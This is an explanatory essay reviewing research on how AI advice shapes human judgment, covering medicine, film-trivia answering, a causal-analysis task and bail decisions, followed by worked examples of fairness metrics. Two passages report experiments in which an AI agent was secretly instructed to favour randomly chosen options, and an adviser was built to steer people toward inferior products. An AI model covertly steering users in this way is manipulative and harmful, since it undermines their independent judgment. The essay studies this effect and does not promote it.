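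Physicians also struggle to unlearn a system's errors, even when they see the results of their decisions. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians imagined treating 60 patients with a rare disease. An AI system had classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was false, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

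The 105 physicians in the first experiment gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated how effective the drug was in each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 50 for both groups, the difference between 70% and 20%. Their average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

The false label therefore made physicians overestimate the drug in the "highly sensitive" group rather than underestimate it in the "low sensitivity" group, probably because they rarely saw "highly sensitive" patients go untreated. On average, a physician left only 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, compared with about 13 of the 30 "low sensitivity" ones. The average rating of 69.5 is almost exactly the recovery rate with the drug, which suggests that many physicians forgot to subtract the patients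 who would have recovered anyway.

The results would have seemed to confirm the classification. At these treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others. The physicians' choices alone account for this 17-point difference. If a hospital's system wrongly put most members of one ethnic group in the "low sensitivity" category, physicians who acted this way would create a disparity in recovery, and the hospital's records would appear to justify it.

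In a second experiment, the drug did not work for anyone, and the physicians did not notice. A label from any source might have the same effect as one from AI, since the team had earlier found the same pattern among anonymous internet users without describing the classification as AI-based. Physicians who considered the AI system more reliable did not respond more strongly to its labels, which also suggests that trust in AI is not the main cause.

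### Answering instead of admitting ignorance

Advice can also affect whether people answer at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this, with 3,132 participants in total. The experiments used six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in "Bend It Like Beckham". The questions were hard for people, and the language model that supplied the advice almost always got them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

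In the first experiment, 36% of people without AI declined, compared with 6% of those who could consult the model. In a close replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, participants with AI saw its advice automatically instead of having to ask for it, and 1% declined, compared with 35% without AI.

Across the conditions with no incentive for accuracy, participants answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. The AI's advice must therefore have replaced correct answers as well as participants' admissions that they didn't know. However, in the one experiment that measured confidence, the average on a scale from 0 to 100 was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

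Financial incentives helped a little. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining. They could therefore expect to gain from answering only if their chance of being right was above 50%. When the researchers reminded participants of the payments before every question, those with access to AI asked for advice less often, and their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. They declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, still far below the 41% among paid participants without AI. These rates imply an average loss of about 6 cents per question with AI and half a cent without it.

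Marcoccia and colleagues go too far when they argue that the participants cannot have been delegating sensibly, given that the advice was almost always wrong. The participants did not know how often the model was wrong, and someone who expects an AI system to be right 80% of the time has good reason to answer. Other models the researchers tried, including GPT-5.5, were often right on five of the six questions. The experiments show that AI advice can make people answer when they would otherwise have declined, but not that people would be equally unwilling to decline after learning from experience that the model was unreliable. Answering in this way leaves people worse off when the advice is bad.

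### When neither option is wrong

Professionals also use AI systems for decisions that have no single correct answer. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested how far experts follow the preferences of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent, in such cases. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with several steps, such as writing and running code.

The researchers recruited 50 professional analysts with experience in estimating cause and effect from data. Each worked for about an hour on the same problem. A fictional farming cooperative offered its members a subsidised advisory service, and the analyst had to estimate how much it raised productivity and recommend whether to extend it to every farm or end it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of roughly 3 to 4%, as IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports. The work involved five decisions, which Turner (2026),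 in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists with both options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Adjusting for differences in levels | Comparing changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Farms to assess | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally |
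| Recommendation | Discontinue | Roll out |

Such choices can decide the result. Suppose nine small farms produce 10 tonnes each and gain 5% from the service, while one large farm produces 110 tonnes and gains nothing. The average gain per farm is 4.5%, which would satisfy the board, but the gain weighted by production is 2.25%, which would not. Both calculations are correct, but the first describes the typical farm and the second describes the cooperative's total output.

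For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the analysts did not know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, not to falsify data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is, an analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative (p < .001).

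Many analysts probably had no opinion before the agent gave one. KIberblick reports that the agent stated its side first in 77% of decisions, and that in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed (p < .001). IT之家 adds that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence.

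The effect on the final recommendation was smaller. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option if the agent favoured it (p = .069), and 23 points more likely to make a recommendation that conflicted with their own estimate if the agent favoured that recommendation (p = .110). Neither difference was statistically significant. The study had less chance of detecting an effect here because each analyst made only one recommendation, compared with four analytical decisions.

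The agent may also have influenced the recommendation indirectly, through the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned sides on the first four decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This result is plausible because the earlier choices determine the estimate on which the recommendation is based, but it comes from only 50 recommendations and needs to be replicated.

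When explaining their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Self-reports are therefore a poor measure of how much people rely on an AI system.

It is harder to judge whether people relied too much on an AI system when both options are defensible. Researchers usually define over-reliance as accepting a wrong recommendation and under-reliance as rejecting a right one, and neither definition applies here. An analyst who is persuaded by a good argument for weighting farms equally has not made an error, and refusing to listen would not be better. There is also no correct weight of advice when there is no true value to get closer to.

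The analysts did violate another norm. A policy recommendation should not depend on an unrelated coin flip, just as a doctor's recommendation should not depend on whether a case gives survival or death rates. Random assignment lets researchers measure this dependence without deciding which option is right. But the norm applies more clearly to the procedure than to the individual analyst, who heard only one side and could not have known that a coin had chosen it. A manager who reads the signed report might reasonably expect the analyst to have considered both options, but for most of the decisions the analyst had not.

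People also follow an AI agent's advice when it favors a clearly worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues with 233 participants. Some consulted an AI adviser secretly designed to promote an inferior option, such as a product with a subscription that was hard to leave. Their odds of preferring an inferior option were 5 to 8 times those of participants with a neutral adviser, yet over three-quarters described the adviser as helpful. The researchers had designed one option to be best, so following the adviser to a worse one was over-reliance in the usual sense.

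Herdagdelen and colleagues tested only one task, using synthetic data and analysts who knew the methods but not farming. According to KIberblick, nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years of experience in analysis, and the researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 people had started. The researchers did not compare the AI agent with a human colleague arguing for a randomly chosen side, so the study does not show that an AI agent is more persuasive than a person.

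IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without the AI agent had severe flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. An organisation that banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence might get reports that are more independent but contain many more mistakes.

Using an agent without instructions to take sides would not remove the problem, because the agent still has preferences. When the researchers ran it without an assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Most teams using it would therefore make the same choices, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation. Coin flips would instead push teams in different directions, and a reader comparing their reports would notice the disagreement.

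## When a model is less biased than the people it advises

Following an AI system's recommendations can make a person less biased if the system is less biased than they are. The argument that models can have this advantage has four premises. People give weight to features that should not matter, and they treat similar cases differently. A model can learn from what later happened to the people being judged instead of from an expert's opinion of them. It applies one rule to everyone. If that rule is bad, the model's owner can inspect and change it, which is much harder to do with a judge's intuition.

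There is good evidence that people are inconsistent. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied about 22,000 decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, on whether to release a defendant on a personal bond or require cash bail. In similar cases, a magistrate made the same choice 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. The difference between these figures is more informative than either figure alone, because chance agreement depends on how often each magistrate grants bonds. The researchers estimate that one pair of magistrates disagrees in 94% of cases where the defendant is 24 or younger.

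Some rulings that seem inconsistent reflect facts missing from the data. For each magistrate, Manchanda and colleagues looked for rulings that no good simple model could predict, and found that these made up between 2% and 33% of cases. They read the records for a sample of these rulings and found an explanation every time: a clerical error, charges in another county, or a detail from the hearing that was not in the database. A model that relied on the database would have lacked the same facts. But such missing details do not easily explain a general disagreement about young defendants, unless the two magistrates see very different young defendants.

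Applying one rule to everyone is only an advantage if the rule is good. A harsh model could affect every defendant in the county, whereas a harsh magistrate affects only those in one courtroom. The same rule can also be unfair to a group if an input means something different for its members. For example, people in a heavily patrolled neighbourhood are more likely to be arrested for the same conduct, so their arrest records are not directly comparable with other people's.

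A model's owner decides whether others can inspect its rule. According to *Psychological AI*, the risk score COMPAS uses more than 130 undisclosed variables. This secrecy is an objection to proprietary products rather than to models in general. After setting aside the unpredictable rulings, Manchanda and colleagues could describe how most of the magistrates ruled with decision trees at most five levels deep, which anyone can read.

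A model also has to predict well enough to be worth following. In an experiment by Dressel and Farid, described in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, 400 people recruited online read short descriptions of real defendants and predicted who would reoffend. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. That paper repeated the experiment with similar results, but found that algorithms beat people on other datasets, especially when people did not learn after each answer whether they had been right.

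### Outcomes that nobody sees

Experts often decide which outcomes are observed, so training a model on outcomes may not free it from their biases. When a judge releases a defendant, the court learns whether the defendant returns for trial and whether the police make a new arrest, but nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. This is the problem of *selective labels*, in which outcomes are known only for people who received one of the possible decisions.

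Suppose 20 defendants have identical court records. The judge releases the ten who come to the hearing with a relative who promises to bring them back, and jails the other ten. One of those released later misses court. A model trained on these records has outcomes only for the released defendants, so it puts the risk at 10% for all 20 and recommends releasing everyone. That is good advice if the jailed defendants would have behaved like the others. But the records are equally consistent with six of the jailed defendants missing court if released, in which case the true risk across the group is 7 in 20, or 35%, and the judge was right to take the relatives into account.

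The same problem occurs in medicine. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) cites earlier work on predicting survival when doctors may withhold life-sustaining treatment. If they withhold it and the patient dies, the record does not show whether treatment would have saved the patient.

Even the visible outcomes can depend on the police. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* describes a model for predicting reoffending that was trained on convictions instead of arrests, so that a wrongful arrest would not count as a new crime. The training data still omits crimes that the police never discovered.

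### How lenient judges help to test a model

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) uses a partial workaround for the problem. Some judges release more defendants than others, and New York City's courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. A lenient judge's cases therefore show how some defendants that a stricter judge would have jailed behave after release.

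In an invented example, two judges each receive 100 defendants with the same mix of risks. A failure is a missed court date or a new arrest. The model ranks the people the lenient judge released by predicted risk and selects the riskiest for jail. Of the ten it ranks highest, seven failed, including four of the top five.

| Who decides | Jailed | Released | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 10 | 90 | 18 |
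| Strict judge | 20 | 80 | 14 |
| Lenient judge, then the model jails 10 more | 20 | 80 | 11 |
| Lenient judge, then the model jails 5 more | 15 | 85 | 14 |

With 20 people in jail, the model's choices lead to 11 failures and the strict judge's to 14. Or the model can match the strict judge's 14 failures while jailing a quarter fewer people. Neither comparison requires guessing how someone would have behaved if released, because the lenient judge had released everyone the model then jails.

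The method can't test a model that releases people whom even lenient judges jail. It also credits the model with the lenient judge's own ten jailings, which would overstate the model's performance if lenient judges were unusually good at spotting the most dangerous defendants.

In one simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues found that following the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" is used loosely here, since Manchanda and colleagues describe the model's task as predicting failure to appear in court. However, all categories of crime fell, including violent crime. Kleinberg and colleagues also report that these gains are possible while reducing racial disparities. The size of the gains depends partly on assumptions about how people whom judges had jailed would behave if released. The simulation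 also assumes that courts follow the model, so it doesn't show what judges do when they receive a score.

The main objection is that judges may have goals that the model doesn't measure. A judge might release a defendant who would otherwise lose a job or the care of a child, and the comparison would count this as a mistake if the defendant then missed court. Kleinberg and colleagues raise this problem, and their results for violent crime and race answer it for two goals that judges plausibly have. But nobody can run the same check on goals for which the records contain no evidence.

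How much this matters depends on what judges are supposed to do. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, write that bail judges' sole legal objective is to release most defendants while minimising the risk of misconduct before trial. If so, a judge who pursues other goals departs from the legal norm, even if the motive is kind. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that many arguments about cash bail concern its effect on the individual, such as whether it punishes the poor. Better predictions of misconduct would not settle those arguments.

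### Equally risky defendants

Arnold and colleagues asked whether judges in New York City release white and Black defendants at the same rate when they are equally likely to commit misconduct, meaning to miss court or be arrested again. They measure discrimination as an average of two gaps:

Δ = (1 − *m*) × *G*₀ + *m* × *G*₁

*G*₀ is the white release rate minus the Black release rate among defendants who would not commit misconduct if released. *G*₁ is the same difference among defendants who would, and *m* is their share of all defendants.

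To calculate this, they need to know the average misconduct risk in each group, including the defendants who were jailed. They estimate it by working out the misconduct rate that a judge who released everyone would see. Suppose that when judges release 70% of Black defendants, 30% of those released commit misconduct, and that this rises to 33% when judges release 80% and 36% when they release 90%. Extending the line to 100% gives an estimate of 39% for all Black defendants. This estimate depends on the assumption that the trend continues beyond the release rates of the most lenient real judges.

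Judges released white defendants at a rate 6.8 percentage points higher than Black defendants. By the researchers' most conservative estimate, the gap was still 4.2 points between defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and 87% of judges had such a gap.

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021), the same researchers applied the measure to an algorithm. They followed the approach of Kleinberg and colleagues, left out race, ethnicity and gender, and set the threshold so that the algorithm would release 73% of defendants, the same share as the judges. Among equally risky defendants, it recommended releasing white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than Black defendants. Most of this gap came from people who would go on to commit misconduct. Their estimates imply that the algorithm would release about 65% of white defendants in this group and 49% of Black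 defendants.

An algorithm that never used race therefore had a larger racial gap than the judges, 7.9 points compared with 4.2. The comparison is rough, because 4.2 is the lowest of several estimates for the judges, but the result is a serious problem for anyone who expects accurate prediction to reduce bias by itself. It doesn't contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, who showed that a release policy can reduce both crime and racial disparities, but someone has to design the policy to do both.

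Selective labels had little effect on the estimated gap. An estimate based only on released defendants was 1.2 points lower than the corrected one.

They mattered much more for accuracy, as Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) found in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*. This study used a simpler model that adds up points for 12 inputs, such as earlier convictions. Each input contributes to the racial gap in scores by an amount that is easy to calculate:

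contribution = difference in the input between equally risky Black and white defendants × the input's weight in the model

If Black defendants have 0.5 more convictions on average than equally risky white defendants, and each conviction adds 4 points to the risk score, convictions add 2 points to the gap between the two groups' scores. In the real data, every input differed between equally risky white and Black defendants, and nearly all the differences raised Black defendants' scores. The total gap was 2.5 percentage points. The researchers removed it by subtracting the racial difference from each input before training the model.

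The new model's mean squared error was also 12.1% lower than the conventional model's. This improvement came from correcting for selective labels, which reduced the error by about 12.5% and left the racial gap almost unchanged. The researchers call the overall result a rare "free lunch", but their second change, which removed the gap, made the model very slightly less accurate. The adjustment also carries a legal risk, because it uses each defendant's race and courts might treat it as disparate treatment.

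All these comparisons define risk partly by new arrests, so if police are quicker to arrest Black defendants for the same behaviour, the true gaps are probably larger. Arnold and colleagues got similar results for their corrected model when they counted only missed court dates, which depend less on policing.

### Pain that the standard grade misses

The outcome in a study of knee pain was easier to observe, because researchers could ask every patient how much pain they felt, whatever treatment a doctor had chosen. Doctors commonly grade knee arthritis from X-rays, using a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the grade may miss something inside it.

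Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from X-rays alone. They used 25,049 images from 2,877 people in the United States, then tested the network on 1,295 others. Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than those of other patients. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same standard grade and 6.1 points among patients with the same score from the network, so the standard grade accounted for 9% of the gap and the network for 43%. The network also accounted for 32% of the gap between richer and poorer patients, compared with 16% for the standard grade.

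The choice of label made this possible. A network that perfectly reproduced the doctors' grades would also have accounted for only 9% of the gap, because it would have missed whatever the grades miss. Stress and hardship can affect reported pain too, but the network's only input was the X-ray, so it could not learn about causes that do not show up on an X-ray.

The network might instead have recognised a patient's race from the image and predicted more pain for that reason, but the researchers found that its scores still predicted pain among patients of the same race. When they removed every Black patient from the training data, the network accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the standard grade did, compared with 4.9 times when it was trained on mixed sets of the same size. By contrast, removing a group made little difference in most of the datasets that Ceccon and colleagues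 studied.

If doctors used the network's score instead of the grade to decide who might need a knee replacement, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified would rise from 11% to 22%. Whether those patients would benefit from surgery is unknown. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and the researchers could not tell which features of the knee it used.

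### Recognising a bias as one's own

An algorithm can also reveal bias to the person whose decisions trained it. In *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024) asked participants to judge the bias in their own decisions and in those of an algorithm trained on their decisions. In some cases, the researchers showed participants their own ratings and falsely said an algorithm had produced them, according to Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*.

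Participants saw more bias in the algorithm's decisions than in their own, even when the two were identical. The difference persisted when they could earn a cash bonus for matching the assessment of another person who had seen the same decisions. They saw as much bias in an algorithm trained on their own decisions as in other people's decisions, so they were probably being lenient with themselves rather than unusually suspicious of algorithms. They were also more willing to correct decisions they attributed to an algorithm.

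This supports the premise that a model's rule is easier to change than a person's habits. But people who see more bias may not see it accurately, and correcting a fair decision would introduce a new bias. In *How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own*, Morewedge told Advanced Science News that the work is at an early stage. People can also miss an algorithm's bias while using it. *Michael is better than Mehmet* reports a hiring experiment in which only 54 of the 130 people who worked with a biased algorithm noticed the bias. Celiktutan and colleagues had asked their participants to look for bias, which few recruiters are asked to do.

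## The fairness metrics, defined and worked out on one example

Bommasani and colleagues compared how often a model recommended white and Black applicants, while Arnold and colleagues compared release rates among equally risky defendants. Both rates are *fairness metrics*, quantities calculated separately for each group and then compared. A model can seem fair by one metric and unfair by another, so this section works them all out on one example.

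Suppose a hospital uses a model to flag patients for a programme of extra care. Groups A and B have 1,000 patients each. The label is whether a patient's record shows a serious illness, and the base rate is 50% in A and 20% in B.

| Group A | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 true positives | 100 false positives | 500 |
| Not flagged | 100 false negatives | 400 true negatives | 500 |

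| Group B | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 true positives | 40 false positives | 200 |
| Not flagged | 40 false negatives | 760 true negatives | 800 |

In the formulas below, Ŷ = 1 means the model flags the patient, Y = 1 means the label is "ill", and G is the patient's group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) sorts the group metrics into three families. The first compares decisions alone, the second decisions among people with the same label, and the third labels among people with the same prediction.

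### Selection rate and demographic parity

The *selection rate* is the share of a group that the model flags:

selection rate = P(Ŷ = 1 | G) = flagged ÷ everyone in the group

The selection rate is 500/1,000 = 50% in group A and 200/1,000 = 20% in group B. *Demographic parity*, also called statistical parity, requires equal selection rates, so this model does not satisfy it. Audits of hiring tools often compare the same two rates as a ratio.

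A gap in selection rates shows that one group gets fewer places, whatever the reason. Because the formula doesn't use the label, a wrong label can't hide the gap, but the metric also can't show whether the gap reflects a real difference in illness. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that even a perfect model fails demographic parity when base rates differ. Here, a model that flagged exactly the ill patients would select 50% of A and 20% of B.

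A model can also satisfy demographic parity while serving one group badly. Suppose the hospital leaves the flags in A alone but flags 500 members of B at random. Both selection rates are now 50%, but only about 100 of the 500 flagged patients in B are ill, and the model misses half of B's ill patients, compared with a fifth of A's. Hardt and colleagues note that this can happen unintentionally when there is little training data for a group. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues describe a deliberate version, in which a company selects unqualified members of a group to justify rejecting the group later.

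### True positive rate and equal opportunity

The *true positive rate* is the share of ill patients whom the model flags:

true positive rate = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G) = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

The true positive rate is 400/500 in A and 160/200 in B, or 80% in both. *Equal opportunity*, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, requires equal true positive rates, so this model satisfies it. In their lending example, this means people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in every group.

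This metric shows when a model misses ill patients more often in one group than in another, but it may not show a disparity within a group. Suppose 100 of B's ill patients live in town and 100 in the countryside, and the model flags all 100 in town but only 60 in the countryside. B's true positive rate is still 80%. The metric also leaves out everyone who isn't ill.

### False positive rate and equalised odds

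The *false positive rate* is the share of patients without the illness whom the model flags:

false positive rate = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G) = false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives)

The rate is 100/500 = 20% in A and 40/800 = 5% in B. *Equalised odds* requires both the true positive rates and the false positive rates to be equal across the groups, so the model doesn't meet it. For bail decisions, Arnold and colleagues used a weighted average of the gaps in these two rates.

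Whether a false positive helps or harms someone depends on the decision. In the hospital, a false positive gives a place on the programme to someone who doesn't need it, so the gap favours A. If the model recommended jail instead, the same numbers would mean that harmless defendants in A were four times as likely to be jailed as those in B.

A group's false positive rate can fall without the group being better off. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a hypothetical case in which prosecutors start to pursue minor drug offences that mostly involve Black people. If courts release these new low-risk defendants, the false positive rate for Black defendants falls, although the new prosecutions arguably harm them. Similarly, if the hospital registered 500 more healthy members of A and flagged none of them, A's rate would drop from 20% to 10% without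 any change for the existing patients.

### Positive predictive value and predictive parity

The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who are ill:

positive predictive value = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G) = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

The positive predictive value is 400/500 in A and 160/200 in B, again 80% in both. *Predictive parity* requires these values to be equal, so the model satisfies it. For a doctor, this means a flag is equally reliable in both groups. According to *FairBED* (2026), healthcare increasingly prioritises this metric.

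Predictive parity can show that a model's flags are less reliable for one group, but it doesn't account for the patients the model doesn't flag. Suppose the model stopped flagging 80 of the patients it had flagged in group B, 64 of them ill and 16 not. The positive predictive value would still be 80% (96/120), but the true positive rate would fall from 80% to 48%.

The model therefore satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity but not demographic parity or equalised odds. When base rates differ, an imperfect model generally cannot satisfy both equalised odds and predictive parity.

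### Calibration within groups

*Calibration within groups* applies to a model's scores instead of its flags. It requires that, among people with the same score, the predicted event is equally frequent in every group and matches the score:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G) = s, for every score s and every group

Suppose the hospital's model gives three different scores and flags everyone above 0.5.

| Score | Patients in A | Ill in A | Patients in B | Ill in B |
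|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 500 | 400 (80%) | 200 | 160 (80%) |
| 0.36 | 250 | 90 (36%) | 25 | 9 (36%) |
| 0.04 | 250 | 10 (4%) | 775 | 31 (4%) |

These scores are calibrated within groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that without calibration, a doctor would have an incentive to treat patients with the same score differently because of their group. This would happen if, for example, 0.80 meant an 80% risk in A and a 60% risk in B.

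A calibration check can reveal that a score overstates one group's risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel found this for women in COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida. Among people who scored 7 out of 10, less than 50% of women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men.

Calibrated scores do not guarantee predictive parity for the flags. If the hospital lowered its threshold to 0.3, it would also flag the patients who score 0.36. The positive predictive value would then be 490/750 = 65% in A and 169/225 = 75% in B, although no score would have changed.

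A more serious weakness is that a model can stay calibrated while ignoring useful information. Suppose it gave every member of B a score of 0.20. Exactly 20% of them are ill, so the score is calibrated, but nobody in B reaches the threshold and all 200 ill patients go without help. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, an illegal practice in which banks denied loans because of neighbourhood. A bank that scores applicants only by postcode can be perfectly calibrated and still turn away reliable borrowers who live in poorer areas. In the hospital example, demographic parity and equal opportunity would both reveal the problem, since B's selection rate and true positive rate would be zero.

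### Individual fairness

All the metrics above compare group totals, so they cannot show whether two similar patients got similar treatment. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) notes that real systems still treat individuals inconsistently when their group metrics look acceptable. Dwork and colleagues proposed a rule for individuals:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is the distance between two people, which is near 0 if they are alike for the purpose of the decision and near 1 if they are very different. M(x) gives the probability of each possible decision about person x, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference in the chance of a "yes". If two patients are 0.1 apart, their chances of being flagged may differ by at most 10 percentage points.

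An ordinary threshold breaks this rule, because patients just below and just above it get opposite results even if their records are almost identical. A model could satisfy the rule by selecting patients near the threshold at random, with better odds for those with higher scores.

Unlike the group metrics, the rule requires someone to decide how similar any two people are. Dwork and colleagues consider this one of the hardest parts of their approach, and suggest that a regulator or civil rights organisation could supply the distance and make it public. The rule doesn't ensure fair treatment if the distance is poorly chosen. Past medical costs, for example, would be a bad measure of similarity for the same reason they were a bad label in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues. And if the distance puts most members of B far from most members of A, the rule allows very different treatment of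 the two groups.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. In simplified notation, for someone in group B whose record is x:

P(Ŷ if G were B | X = x, G = B) = P(Ŷ if G were A | X = x, G = B)

This is different from changing the group in the record and leaving everything else alone, because group membership may have affected the rest of the record. Suppose that members of B visit doctors twice less per year than equally ill members of A because they live further from a clinic. A patient in B has made three visits. The calculation takes three steps:

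1. Infer the background facts that don't depend on the group. This patient is ill enough to have made five visits without the longer journey.
2. Change the patient's group to A.
3. Work out the new record, which now shows five visits, and run the model again.

A model that scores patients by their visits and ignores their group gives this patient 3 in the real world and 5 in the imagined one, so it is unfair by this definition. A model that adds two visits for every member of B gives 5 in both, so it is fair even though it uses the patient's group. Kusner and colleagues make the same point about an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. If members of one race also tend to prefer red cars but have no more accidents than others, the insurer overcharges them without recording race.

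Counterfactual fairness requires a causal model, an account of what affects what. If members of B made fewer visits because they were healthier, adding two visits would be a mistake. Statistics alone often can't settle such causal questions. Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations in which the labels, groups and scores have the same joint distribution, so any metric calculated from them has the same value in both. Yet the best score draws directly on group membership in one situation and uses only a relevant feature, such as income, in the other.

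An error in the causal model can therefore make an unfair decision appear fair. For example, if caste affects education, comparing equally educated people may hide discrimination instead of removing it (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). In the experiments reported in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026), random errors in an estimated background variable did little harm. But when the estimate absorbed bias from the other inputs, unfairness grew in proportion to that bias until it levelled off.

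The definition also doesn't require accuracy, so a model that flipped a coin for each patient would satisfy it. Counterfactual fairness can even be the wrong goal. If discrimination made a group poorer and therefore sicker, its members' extra illness would be an effect of their group membership, and a strictly counterfactually fair model would have to ignore it when allocating care. Kusner and colleagues mention variants that let some effects of group membership influence the decision.

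### When the label is wrong

The true positive rate, false positive rate, positive predictive value and calibration are all calculated as if the recorded labels were correct. Suppose that another 100 patients in B are ill but undiagnosed, so B has 300 ill patients instead of 200. The model and its flags stay the same. The table shows the metrics calculated from the recorded labels and from the correct ones, for different numbers of these 100 patients flagged by the model.

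| Metric | A | B, recorded labels | B, correct labels, none of the 100 flagged | B, correct labels, 20 of the 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 53% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% | 80% | 90% |

The model satisfies equal opportunity under the recorded labels, but under the correct ones it misses 40 to 47% of B's ill patients and only 20% of A's. Predictive parity still holds under the correct labels if the model flagged none of the 100 mislabeled patients, because that metric counts only flagged patients. If the model flagged 20 of them, a larger share of its flags is correct in B than in A.

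*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* derives a formula for the case where the labels are right for everyone the model selects, but some positive cases among the others go unrecorded. In the terms of this example, the 2026 paper shows that

recorded true positive rate = real true positive rate × (patients who are ill ÷ patients recorded as ill)

For B, this gives 53.3% × 300/200 = 80%. Two groups can therefore have the same recorded rate but different real rates when diagnosis is less complete in one of them.

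A model can satisfy every metric that uses the label and still be badly wrong. One that predicted the recorded labels perfectly would flag 500 patients in A and 200 in B. Its true positive rate and positive predictive value would be 100% in both groups, its false positive rate would be zero, and scores of 1 and 0 would be calibrated. It would still miss a third of the ill patients in B. In simulations from *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), scores stayed calibrated to a biased label however strong the bias became. Hardt and colleagues warn that the label may be biased and that passing their test does not prove a model fair.

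A small number of label errors can reverse a fairness finding. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) studied what happens if some white defendants reoffend without being arrested. COMPAS appeared calibrated by race when they used arrests as the label, but it would fail the test if there were 20 such hidden reoffenders, all with a score of 8. In data from Pennsylvania, a model appeared to overstate the risk of white offenders, but this could disappear if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest. Both figures assume the hidden cases are arranged in the way that most easily changes the result, so they show how fragile the findings are, not how many arrests are missing.

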